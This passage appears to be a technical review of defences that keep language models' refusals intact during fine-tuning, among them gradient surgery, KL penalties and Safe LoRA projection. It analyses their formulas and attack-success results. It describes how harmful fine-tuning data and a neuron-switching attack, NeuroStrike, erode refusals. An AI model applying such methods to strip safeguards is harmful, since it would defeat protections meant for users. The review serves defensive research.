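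Suppose the original model begins its answer to a harmful prompt with "I" (as in "I can't help") 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time. If fine-tuning changes these figures to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The divergence returns to zero once the model is back at 90% and 10%, whereas a supervised loss with "I" as the target would keep pushing the probability of "I" towards 100%.

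The KL loss therefore penalizes the model for departing from the original, but only on safety prompts. At the first step the two models are identical, so the safety gradient is zero and SafeGrad trains normally. This gradient grows as the model drifts.

### How strongly the gradients conflict

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the task and safety gradients at five harmful ratios.

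| Harmful ratio | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The conflict between the fine-tuning and safety gradients grows steadily with the share of harmful data, but it stays small. Projection removes a share of the fine-tuning gradient's squared length equal to the square of the cosine between the two gradients. That share is 0.25% at a cosine of −0.05, and only 2.6% when every example is harmful. To first order, projection slows learning of the customer's task by the same percentage, so it should reduce accuracy only slightly.

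These cosines are still far larger than chance would produce. With ten million trainable weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0003 in size. A small conflict can also add up if it keeps pointing the same way. If 1,000 steps of length 1 each have a component of 0.05 along one harmful direction and are otherwise random, the harmful components add up to 50, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave a displacement of about 32. Real training is less regular, but because of this accumulation, removing even 0.25% of each step's squared length could matter.

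The effect of surgery also depends on the gradients' lengths. At a cosine of −0.05, the plain sum u + a raises the safety loss only if u is more than 20 times as long as a. If they are equally long, surgery only raises the weight on safety from 1 to 1.05. The KL gradient starts at zero, so the task gradient may well be much longer early in training. If so, surgery would make the most difference then.

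It is less clear whether harmless data conflicts with safety. The cosine of 0.02 suggests that it doesn't, but other measurements suggest that it does. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K mathematics problems produces gradients that degrade safety, as harmful data does. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found negative dot products in a large fraction of steps when they trained Llama on harmless film reviews, the same task Yi and colleagues used by default. The models and safety losses differed, so the answer probably depends on how one measures safety.

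Guo and colleagues conclude from experiments with low-conflict examples that gradient conflict is sufficient but not necessary for safety to collapse. When harmless data weakens refusals without gradient conflict, surgery has nothing to remove, and only the KL loss can resist the change. Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad's safety on datasets with 5% to 25% harmful examples, so their results don't cover entirely harmless datasets.

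### Results across ratios, tasks and models

The main experiment extends the first section's film-review test of Gemma-3-4B to SafeGrad and other defences. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a response Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe, and the average accuracy on the labelling task.

| Method | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
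| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 | 49.36 | 94.29 |
| Lisa | 13.1 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 32.84 | 94.08 |
| SafeInstr | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 22.84 | 94.22 |
| PTST | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 | 11.70 | 93.39 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.02 | 93.71 |

SafeGrad's unsafe rate barely changed as the harmful ratio rose, while every other method became much less safe. Its accuracy was 0.58 points below plain fine-tuning, a difference of about five of the 872 test sentences. PTST, the best alternative, doesn't use trusted examples. It leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and puts them back when people use the model.

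At a harmful ratio of 5%, SafeInstr, which uses no gradient surgery, did as well as SafeGrad. Linear interpolation between the first two measured cosines gives zero at a ratio of about 7%, so at 5% the gradients may not conflict on average. Plain fine-tuning at that ratio still made the model unsafe, so the average cosine is a poor guide to safety. With ten examples per batch, about 40% of batches would contain at least one harmful example, and the gradients from those batches could conflict with the safety gradient even if the rest did not.

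SafeGrad also worked on other tasks and models. These figures are again averages over the five harmful ratios.

| Model and task | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, SafeGrad | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, news topics | 42.00 | 3.86 | 86.73 | 85.91 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 33.22 | 3.80 | 60.00 | 66.20 |
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 53.06 | 2.92 | 94.73 | 94.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 45.52 | 5.78 | 95.27 | 94.95 |

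The higher accuracy on GSM8K is unexpected because, to first order, surgery can only slow learning of the customer's task. The KL loss may have kept the model closer to its original state, preserving mathematical skill that plain fine-tuning damaged.

The setup of these experiments favours SafeGrad because the harmful training examples, the trusted examples and the test prompts all came from versions of the same dataset, BeaverTails. A real customer's harmful data might look very different from the provider's trusted set.

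SafeGrad needed very few trusted examples. At a harmful ratio of 10%, the unsafe rate was 4.6% with 10 examples, 3.5% with 20 and 3.9% with 200. But it needed more computing resources than plain fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues multiplied GPU memory by time and found that SafeGrad used 27.7 gigabyte-hours, compared with 7.3 for plain fine-tuning. Much of the difference comes from running the original model alongside the one in training, since surgery with a supervised loss, which doesn't run the original model, used only 14.4.

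### Is it the surgery or the KL loss?

SafeGrad makes two changes at once, and a provider would want to know which one makes the model safe. The comparison that comes closest to answering this uses a harmful ratio of 20%.

| | Supervised safety loss | KL safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without surgery | 32.7% (SafeInstr) | not tested |
| With surgery | 11.7% | 4.4% |

With gradient surgery in place, switching from the supervised loss to the KL loss lowered the unsafe rate by 7.3 points. The drop was larger when there was little trusted data. With 10 trusted examples and a harmful ratio of 10%, the unsafe rate was 31.5% with the supervised loss and 4.6% with the KL loss.

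It is harder to tell how much surgery contributes, because SafeGrad also gives safety much more weight than SafeInstr does. SafeInstr mixes 100 trusted examples with 1,000 from the customer, so safety contributes about a tenth as much to the average gradient as the customer's task. With ρ = 1, SafeGrad adds the two gradients at equal weight, even before any correction. This tenfold increase in safety's relative weight may account for some of the 21-point improvement from 32.7% to 11.7%.

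Yi and colleagues did not test the KL loss without surgery, and the KL loss alone might also have kept unsafe responses to about 4%. The results therefore support SafeGrad as a whole but don't show that it works because it removes the conflicting component.

Varying ρ, the weight on the KL loss, also doesn't show whether surgery or the KL loss keeps the model safe. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the unsafe rate only from 4.4% to 3.4%, while accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. Surgery may have already removed the conflict between the fine-tuning and safety gradients, so that extra weight on safety added little, or the KL loss may have been strong enough at 0.5 to protect the model by itself.

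Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on KL penalties without surgery in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to classify news articles, with 10% harmful data, and applied the penalty to the customer's own examples. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 73.0% with the penalty, compared with 95.0% for plain fine-tuning. On harmful examples, the original model has to continue an answer that already complies, which weakens the refusal signal the penalty is meant to preserve.

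Wang and colleagues then applied the penalty only to 50 tokens typical of refusals, gave the most important tokens more weight, and mixed in predictions that the original model made without seeing the prompt. The attack success rate fell to 13.5%, and accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 89.9% for plain fine-tuning. So a KL penalty can protect refusals well without projection, but how well it works depends heavily on where one applies it. The missing experiment is more important because SafeGrad applies the penalty to trusted prompts with safe answers, which should avoid the problem of compliant answers.

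### Tests by other researchers

SafeGrad did less well in *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with the paper's own method, also called SPARD. The experiments used a harmful ratio of 10%, with the harmful examples taken from one of four datasets at a time. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four datasets.

| Model and task | Before | Plain | SafeInstr | SafeGrad | SPARD |
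|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 19.02 | 87.93 | 73.59 | 30.18 | 9.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 30.60 | 91.36 | 82.01 | 71.77 | 12.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenBookQA (science) | 19.02 | 40.29 | 41.69 | 20.63 | 14.54 |

SafeGrad nearly preserved Qwen's original safety on the science task, but it largely failed on Llama. With one of the four datasets, Llama complied with 98.4% of harmful requests after SafeGrad and 99.8% after plain fine-tuning. SafeGrad also reduced Llama's mathematics accuracy from 72.3% to 64.3%. The learning rate was five times the one Yi and colleagues used. Larger steps make a first-order correction less reliable, though this may not be the reason for the failure.

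SPARD uses projection to correct damage already done to safety, rather than reacting to the direction of the next step as SafeGrad does. It takes an ordinary step on the customer's data and then checks the safety loss on a trusted example. If the loss is above a threshold, SPARD moves the weights back towards the region where it is below the threshold. For example, if the loss is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 and the safety gradient g has a squared length of 5, SPARD moves the weights by −(0.3/5)g, or −0.06g. To first order, this lowers the loss by 0.06 × 5 = 0.3, to the threshold.

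In practice, Chen and colleagues cap the multiplier at the learning rate, 0.00005. In the example, the cap would apply unless the squared length of g exceeded 6,000. SPARD therefore probably takes an ordinary training step on safety data most times it intervenes. This is much like replay that runs only when the safety loss is too high. SPARD never removes anything from the customer's gradient.

SPARD also chooses varied trusted examples that resemble the customer's data, including the harmful part. This selection explains some of its advantage over SafeGrad, but even with randomly chosen examples, its average attack success rate on Qwen and GSM8K was 15.85%, about half of SafeGrad's. SPARD added 8% to training time, compared with 54% for SafeGrad. At least in this setting, a provider could protect refusals better without gradient surgery.

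### Correcting one gradient at random

SafeGrad always corrects the customer's gradient, whereas NeuronGuard picks one of the two gradients at random whenever they conflict, projects it away from the other, and adds the two together. Gao and colleagues chose this rule so that training would not consistently favour either objective.

NeuronGuard defends against attacks that come after fine-tuning, so its experiments use harmless customer data. The main attack is NeuroStrike, which finds the few neurons most responsible for refusals and switches them off. NeuronGuard trains simple classifiers on each layer's activations to find the 5% of neurons that best indicate a harmful prompt, and repeats this search every 200 steps. It trains the model to refuse both normally and with those neurons set to zero, so other neurons have to learn to support refusals. It also adds a KL loss to keep the model's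 outputs similar in both cases.

In Llama-3.1-8B trained on film reviews, NeuronGuard lowered the success rate of the NeuroStrike attack from 89% to 4%. Task accuracy was 92%, compared with 93% without the defence. An ablation changed only how NeuronGuard combined the gradients.

| Gradient rule | NeuroStrike success | Highest success of five jailbreaks | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 80% | 15% | 59% |
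| Project both gradients | 22% | 17% | 66% |
| Project one at random | 4% | 1% | 92% |

Projection appears to have a very large effect here, but its size is hard to explain. With a task gradient u = (2, 1) and a safety gradient a = (−1, 1), correcting the task gradient gives an update of (0.5, 2.5), and correcting the safety gradient gives (1.4, 2.2). Choosing between these corrections with equal probability gives an average update of (0.95, 2.35), which is halfway between the plain sum, (1, 2), and the result of projecting both gradients, (0.9, 2.7). The same holds for any two conflicting gradients. This suggests that the random rule would perform somewhere between those two methods, but its accuracy was at least 26 points higher than either.

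Gao and colleagues argue that projecting both gradients makes the update unnecessarily small. That can happen when the gradients conflict strongly, but in this example projecting both gives the longest update. Projection acts like a change in the loss weights, but that doesn't obviously explain the 59% accuracy either, because accuracy stayed between 89% and 93% when Gao and colleagues varied the weight on safety from 0.5 to 2 in the full method. An accuracy of 59% is not far above guessing on a task with two labels, so training may have become unstable for some other reason.

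The random rule also gives up SafeGrad's first-order protection of the safety loss. If the task gradient is twice as long, (4, 2), and NeuronGuard corrects the safety gradient, the update is (3.4, 3.2). Its dot product with the safety gradient is −0.2, so the step raises the safety loss. SafeGrad's update would lower it in the same situation. Gao and colleagues did not test a version that always corrects the task gradient, so we can't tell from their ablation whether choosing at random is better than always putting safety first.

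## Does Safe LoRA's projection preserve safety and task skill?

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, edits a finished adapter using only the published weights of an aligned model, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, and of the base model it was made from. Unlike SafeGrad and SPARD, it doesn't need trusted safety examples or control over the training run. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* made it the only projection method in a 2026 retest because it is simple and takes little compute.

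### How Safe LoRA edits an adapter

Safe LoRA treats each weight matrix that has an adapter separately. If Δ = BA is the adapter's update to that matrix, the procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's: V = W_aligned − W_base.
2. Build a square matrix C from V.
3. Multiply the update by C, and compute the cosine of the angle between Δ and CΔ, treating each as one long list of numbers.
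4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace Δ with CΔ. Otherwise, keep Δ.

Since C(BA) = (CB)A, a developer only needs to replace B with CB, and the adapter keeps its size and rank. Instead of using a threshold, a developer can also replace a fixed number of adapters, starting with those with the lowest cosines.

The method assumes that V captures what safety training added to the base model, and that fine-tuning becomes dangerous when it moves the weights in other directions. Replacing every adapter would be safest but could erase the new skill, so Safe LoRA uses a threshold to replace only the adapters whose directions differ most from their projections under C.

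### Why the exact formula should change nothing

Hsu and colleagues give two formulas for C. The exact one is the standard projector onto the space that V's columns span:

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This removes something only if V's columns leave part of the output space uncovered. When V is square and has full rank, they cover all of it. V then has an inverse, and the formula collapses:

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

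Multiplying by the identity matrix I leaves the adapter unchanged, so the cosine in step 3 is always 1 and no threshold below 1 would trigger a replacement. If V lacks full rank, VᵀV has no inverse and the formula is undefined.

The square case matters here because Hsu and colleagues attach adapters to the query and value matrices in Llama-2-7B's attention layers, which are all 4,096 × 4,096. The difference between two trained matrices of that size will almost certainly have full rank, even if a few directions account for most of it.

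Their results with the exact formula are therefore puzzling. After training on purely harmful data, Llama-2 had a harmfulness score of 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. The exact formula should have left that score unchanged, but they report that it fell to 1.18. Rounding error may be the reason. If V stretches some directions 10,000 times as much as others, VᵀV stretches them 100 million times as much, and 32-bit arithmetic can't accurately invert such a matrix. The computed projection matrix could then be far from the identity.

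### The fast formula shrinks the adapter

Hsu and colleagues use a cheaper formula in their main experiments:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Computing this C took 0.0086 seconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact formula. The fast formula multiplies each direction by a factor that depends on how strongly V acts along it. It is therefore not a projector, which multiplies every direction by either 0 or 1, so that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It also does not approximate the exact formula.

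Suppose V has 0.3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exact formula gives the identity. For the fast formula, VVᵀ has 0.09 and 0.01 on its diagonal and ‖V‖ is about 0.316, so C multiplies the two directions by about 0.28 and 0.03. An update whose only nonzero column is (1, 3) becomes (0.28, 0.09), and its length falls by more than 90%, from 3.16 to 0.30. Its direction also changes, with a cosine of 0.6 between the original and projected updates.

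The result also depends on the scale of V, whereas a true projector depends only on V's directions. If every entry of V were ten times larger, C would also be ten times larger, and this update would become (2.8, 0.9).

The fast formula scales an adapter by a different factor along each of C's perpendicular directions, and these factors add up to ‖V‖. A matrix with d rows and d columns has d such directions, so the average factor is ‖V‖/d, which equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries (about 0.16 in the example). The weights of a large language model are typically a few hundredths in size, and alignment training usually changes them by less than that, so the average factor for a real adapter is tiny. V's strongest directions can have much larger factors, but the formula nearly erases an adapter that doesn't happen to follow them.

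The fast formula also changes what the cosine test measures. With a true projector, the cosine equals the length of the projected update divided by the original length, so a low value means most of the update lies outside the protected space. With the fast formula, the update (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.03). The cosine between the two is 1, so the update passes the test unaltered, even though it lies entirely along V's weaker direction. The test detects updates whose direction C would change, which tend to be mixtures of strong and weak directions.

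### Results on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma

The original experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. Hsu and colleagues put rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each of its 32 layers, for a total of 64 adapters. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot". MT-Bench rates general chat ability from 1 to 10, and Rouge-1 measures word overlap between a model's summary and a reference summary.

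| Training data | Method | Skill | Harmfulness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | MT-Bench 6.31, Rouge-1 34.00 | 1.06 | 3.03% |
| 100 harmful examples | LoRA | MT-Bench 4.54 | 4.66 | 95.76% |
| 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | MT-Bench 6.34 | 1.06 | 3.03% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries, 100 harmful examples | LoRA | Rouge-1 50.66 | 2.63 | 45.45% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries, 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | Rouge-1 49.79 | 1.30 | 8.79% |
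| 1,000 dialogue summaries | LoRA | Rouge-1 49.57 | 1.27 | 9.70% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries | Safe LoRA | Rouge-1 50.96 | 1.06 | 3.94% |
| Alpaca (50,098 ordinary instructions) | LoRA | MT-Bench 5.06 | 2.25 | 86.67% |
| Alpaca (50,098 ordinary instructions) | Safe LoRA | MT-Bench 5.62 | 1.09 | 6.67% |

For the purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues replaced all 64 adapters. For the mixed summaries, they used a threshold of 0.35, which meant replacing only seven, or 11%. The model kept about 95% of its Rouge-1 improvement from fine-tuning, and most of the safety loss disappeared. When they varied the number of replaced adapters, seven gave a good balance, and replacing more tended to lower the Rouge-1 score.

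SafeInstr did nearly as well on the mixed summaries with just ten safety examples, reaching an attack success rate of 10.30% and a Rouge-1 score of 50.21. On Alpaca, its attack success rate was still 80%, but ten safety examples among 50,000 others is a weak form of replay. The Alpaca results also show that counting refusal phrases can overstate harm. An 86.67% attack success rate came with an average harmfulness score of 2.25, so many of the "successful" answers were probably not very harmful.

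In another experiment, Hsu and colleagues raised the harmful share of the summary data from 10% to 30% and then 50%, and replaced 7, 18 and 34 adapters respectively. Safe LoRA's attack success rates were 12.0%, 8.8% and 10.3%, compared with 18.2%, 66.7% and 80.9% for ordinary LoRA, and Rouge-1 stayed near 49. A company that doesn't know how much of a customer's data is harmful would not know how many adapters to replace. Ordinary LoRA's attack success rate was 18.2% here but 45.45% in the main experiment, with nearly the same share of harmful data, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

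Safe LoRA worked less well on other models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hsu and colleagues had to replace about 35% of the adapters, which they attribute to the model's weaker alignment. On the mixed summaries, Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate from 20.61% to 10.30% and Rouge-1 from 49.37 to 49.04. SafeInstr had an attack success rate of 8.48% and a Rouge-1 of 48.92. When the summaries contained no harmful examples, Safe LoRA made Llama-3 only slightly safer and lowered Rouge-1 from 49.04 to 47.64. On Gemma, it reduced attack success from 93.33% to 32.42%, still far above the original model's 2.12%, and lowered Rouge-1 by 3.5 points.

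### Is it projection or deletion?

If the fast formula nearly deletes an adapter, applying it to every adapter should restore the original model. With purely harmful fine-tuning data, the results were about what a developer would get by discarding the adapter. Llama-2's attack success rate returned to its original 3.03%, and its MT-Bench score was within 0.03 of the original. Fine-tuning had raised Llama-3's MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, and projection lowered it to 5.05. When Llama-2 was fully fine-tuned instead, projection also returned its attack success rate to 3.03%.

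Two other observations fit this explanation. When Hsu and colleagues built V by subtracting a version of the model they had made unsafe with harmful training data, instead of the base model, the results were almost the same. The choice of V would matter little if C mainly shrinks the update. They also justify replacing all the adapters after harmful training by the large distance between Δ and CΔ. If CΔ is close to zero, that distance mostly measures the size of the update.

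The experiment on mixed summaries is harder to explain by shrinkage alone, because the model could still summarise dialogues. But Safe LoRA left 57 of the 64 adapters unchanged, and those may have been enough for that task. Safe LoRA's benefit could come from its choice of which adapters to weaken. One could test this by deleting the same seven adapters outright, or seven chosen at random, but Hsu and colleagues report neither test.

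### Choosing the threshold

No single threshold works for every model. Hsu and colleagues used 0.35 for Llama-2. *CSULoRA* reports that on newer models this value affected very few adapters and gave nearly the same results as ordinary LoRA, so its comparison used 0.5, the default in the released code. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) also used 0.5, with one rerun at 1.0, and did not tune the value for each model. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) used values from 0.85 to 0.95. It used Zephyr-7B as the aligned model because Mistral-7B-Instruct gave poor results, and it concludes that Safe LoRA needs an aligned model that is already strong.

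Some of this variation arises because the lowest cosine that any update can have depends on how unevenly V acts on different directions. If V has 0.3 and 0.1 on its diagonal, no update can have a cosine below 0.6, so thresholds of 0.35 and 0.5 would never trigger a replacement. With 0.3 and 0.2, the minimum is 0.92. The same threshold can therefore be strict for one weight matrix and have no effect on another.

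Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, tuned Safe LoRA's threshold between 0.1 and 1.0 on four models. Higher thresholds replaced more adapters, which made the models safer but worse at the task. They compared the tuned versions with their own method, SafeMERGE, which uses the same cosine test but blends each flagged adapter with one trained on safety examples:

new update = α × (task update) + (1 − α) × (safety update)

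α was 0.8 for the Llama models and 0.7 for the Qwen models, so most of the task update remains. The models in the following comparison were trained on GSM8K mathematics, with no harmful examples added. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then the percentage of unsafe responses on DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts.

| Model | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.67 / 5.0 | 27.37 / 27.8 | 26.15 / 10.2 | 26.96 / 7.5 |
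| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.80 / 11.3 | 78.24 / 28.3 | 77.90 / 15.1 | 78.50 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.38 / 18.2 | 70.13 / 25.3 | 74.37 / 22.3 | 72.90 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.60 / 14.2 | 77.00 / 22.1 | 78.10 / 19.4 | 78.40 / 10.1 |

Safe LoRA reversed more than three quarters of the safety loss in both Llama models, but only 42% in Qwen-2 and 34% in Qwen-2.5. After training on biomedical questions, it instead reversed 83% of the loss in Qwen-2 and 24% in Llama-2. It consistently preserved the new skill, and it raised Qwen-2's accuracy above that of the unedited adapter. Six passes over the GSM8K data may have moved the weights too far, and shrinking some adapters may have moved them back.

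SafeMERGE was safer than Safe LoRA in all eight comparisons, but it used a safety adapter trained on up to 2,500 safety examples. Merging could therefore add safety that the original model never had, while Safe LoRA can at best undo what fine-tuning did. For example, Qwen-2 gave unsafe responses to 18.2% of the prompts before any fine-tuning and to 8.2% after merging.

Djuhera and colleagues also tested whether the cosine is a good way to choose adapters. When they instead chose by the distance between the original and projected updates, Llama-3.1 scored 42.10 on GSM8K with 17.4% unsafe responses, both much worse than with the cosine. This supports using the cosine, but something else may have gone wrong in that run. A score of 42.10 is more than 30 points below the original model, which is surprising for a blend of two small adapters.

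### Adding the constraint during training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, build the constraint into training, so that the adapter can adjust to it. AsFT (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning) adds a penalty to the task loss:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C)Δ‖²

C is the exact projector V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and λ, normally 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The term (I − C)Δ is the part of the update outside the directions that V covers. AsFT therefore penalizes movement outside those directions but still allows it.

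Yang and colleagues compared it with Safe LoRA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 1,000 training examples from AG News, a dataset of news articles to sort by topic. For Safe LoRA, they tried replacing different numbers of adapters and chose 40 as the best compromise. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for each share of harmful data, and the average accuracy on the news task.

| Method | Clean data | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average | Accuracy |
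|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 2.4 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 24.4 | 46.8 | 21.5 | 83.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 2.4 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 6.8 | 81.0 |
| AsFT | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 83.8 |

AsFT's lower average comes entirely from the last harmful ratio. Over the other four, Safe LoRA averages 3.45% and AsFT 3.6%. AsFT is more accurate at every ratio. On GSM8K, AsFT has a much clearer safety advantage, averaging 12.1% unsafe responses against 28.3% for Safe LoRA, and the two are almost equally accurate.

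AsFT also did better than Safe LoRA on other models, though not always on task accuracy. On the news task with 10% harmful data, Llama-3-8B gave 15.2% unsafe responses with AsFT and 26.4% with Safe LoRA. Its accuracy was 92.3% with AsFT and 87.8% with Safe LoRA. Qwen-2-7B scored 63.4% on GSM8K with AsFT, 50.4% with Safe LoRA and 66.4% with ordinary LoRA. On Gemma-2-9B, Safe LoRA was more accurate than AsFT (77.0% against 74.2%) and only slightly less safe.

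It is less clear that AsFT works because of the directions it penalises. If V is a square matrix of full rank, C is the identity, so I − C is zero and the penalty disappears. The penalty evidently had an effect in the experiments, because raising λ made the models safer. In their own measurements, Yang and colleagues treat V as one long vector, which is a single direction in weight space. If the penalty also uses V in this form, it covers every direction but one.

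Yang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.0006 between harmful updates and that one direction, and they take this near-orthogonality as a sign that danger lies outside V. Random updates are also nearly orthogonal to it, with an average cosine of 0.0085, which means that more than 99.99% of their squared length lies outside it too. If V is a single direction, AsFT's penalty on a harmful update equals a penalty on its whole squared length to within one part in a million, so AsFT would be almost identical to the ordinary penalty on departing from the starting model.

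Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, penalising only the component along V, and the model stayed unsafe at every penalty strength. They conclude that the direction of the penalty matters, but we would expect this result even if V had nothing to do with safety, because blocking one direction out of millions would hardly restrict training. Penalising the whole update with the same λ would be a better comparison.

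A variant of AsFT for models whose base weights are unavailable provides more direct evidence. It finds harmful directions by training on harmful data, then steers fine-tuning away from them. On the news task, averaged over five dataset sizes, it lowered unsafe responses from 14.8% to 9.0% with no loss of accuracy. Restricting harmful directions alone therefore gave some protection, though less than standard AsFT, which lowered unsafe responses to 3.2%.

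Yang and colleagues also moved the weights of three models by hand and measured how far the weights could move before the models became unsafe. The weights could move 13 to 67 times as far along V as along a harmful direction. Yang and colleagues call the safe region a "narrow safety basin". But earlier work that they cite found that models also stay safe after modest movements in random directions, which are nearly perpendicular to V, so leaving V's direction can't be dangerous in itself.

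### Shrinking by a formula instead of a threshold

CSULoRA (closest safe update LoRA), from May 2026, edits finished adapters as Safe LoRA does, but it has no threshold to tune and openly shrinks the update instead of projecting it. It also avoids the problem of the identity matrix by keeping only V's leading directions, enough to account for 95% of its squared size. It does this separately for the layer's inputs and its outputs. Let P and Q be the projectors onto the leading output and input directions. The update then splits into four perpendicular blocks:

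- PΔQ, which lies within the leading directions on both sides
- PΔ(I − Q), which lies within them only on the output side
- (I − P)ΔQ, which lies within them only on the input side
- (I − P)Δ(I − Q), which lies outside them on both sides

CSULoRA keeps PΔQ unchanged. For the others, it looks for a new update X that stays close to Δ but has smaller blocks:

minimise ½‖X − Δ‖² + ½ × (sum of λ_b‖X_b‖² over the other three blocks)

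Because the blocks are perpendicular, each has its own solution. Setting the derivative to zero gives X_b − Δ_b + λ_bX_b = 0, so X_b = Δ_b / (1 + λ_b). The penalty for each block depends on its squared size E_b, the squared size E₀ of the block PΔQ, and the total E:

λ_b = E_b / (E₀ + 0.05E)

Suppose PΔQ and the two mixed blocks each have a squared size of 1, and the block outside both sets of directions has a squared size of 7. The denominator is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. CSULoRA multiplies each mixed block by 0.6 and the outside block by 0.18, which shortens the whole update by 56%. The smallest possible factor is 1/21, or about 0.05, which applies when the entire update lies in one penalised block. The edited update can have a higher rank than the original adapter, so a final step replaces it with the closest matrix of the original rank.

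*CSULoRA* tests Safe LoRA on 19,000 examples of following precise instructions mixed with 1,000 unsafe examples. Skill in the table is the average of four IFEval scores. SPLoRA deletes whole adapters that it identifies as harmful, and it deleted ten in this comparison.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B skill | Attack success | Gemma-3-4B skill | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.57 | 2.69% | 76.50 | 2.50% |
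| LoRA | 82.96 | 60.58% | 84.42 | 48.85% |
| Safe LoRA, threshold 0.5 | 80.89 | 62.12% | 85.06 | 4.04% |
| SPLoRA | 81.21 | 52.31% | 86.77 | 50.19% |
| SaLoRA | 81.59 | 40.58% | 85.00 | 54.62% |
| CSULoRA | 79.20 | 1.73% | 85.78 | 1.35% |

Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma but failed on Llama, where it lowered task skill by two points and left the model as unsafe as before. A higher threshold might have helped, so the comparison is better evidence of how the default setting performs than of the best Safe LoRA could do. SaLoRA also did badly on both models, which supports the earlier suspicion that it can't withstand harmful training data.

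CSULoRA restored safety on both models without tuning. On Llama, it kept 60% of the skill gained in fine-tuning, compared with 78% for Safe LoRA. On Gemma, it lost none of that skill. The evidence is thin because it comes from two small models, one random seed and a safety test that only searches answers for refusal phrases.

SPLoRA's failure shows that deleting a few adapters isn't always enough. But CSULoRA weakens every adapter, while SPLoRA left most of them at full strength, so the comparison doesn't show that CSULoRA's blocks matter. A fairer test would shrink all the adapters evenly, as weight averaging does, until their total length matched CSULoRA's. *CSULoRA* does not include such a test, so it doesn't measure the benefit of using V to decide what to shrink.

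## Do safety and capability occupy separate directions in the weights?

Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA all use the difference between an aligned model and its base model to find the directions that matter for safety. These methods can preserve safety without blocking useful learning only if those directions matter much less for other skills. GuardSpace relies on a similar separation among a layer's input directions. In OGPSA, Sun, Zhang and colleagues make the reverse assumption, treating the span of their reference gradients as a "general-capability subspace" that safety training can avoid. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) formally assumes that a few directions of high curvature account for most of an aligned behaviour's sensitivity, and that small movements in the other directions do little harm.

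### Filtering updates through the alignment directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on three Qwen-2.5 models and two Llama models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. For each weight matrix, they computed two differences, one between the aligned model and its base, and one between the base and a version they had fine-tuned on safe answers from BeaverTails. They used the leading output directions from each difference's singular value decomposition to define a candidate safety subspace. With those directions as the columns of U, the projector onto the subspace is P = UUᵀ.

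They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails. "Parallel" projection keeps PΔ, the part of each update Δ inside the subspace, and "orthogonal" projection keeps the rest. As controls, they repeated the projections with randomly chosen directions from the same decomposition and with directions from a random matrix.

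Their first measure, the energy-kept ratio, is the share of an update's squared size that lies in the subspace:

‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

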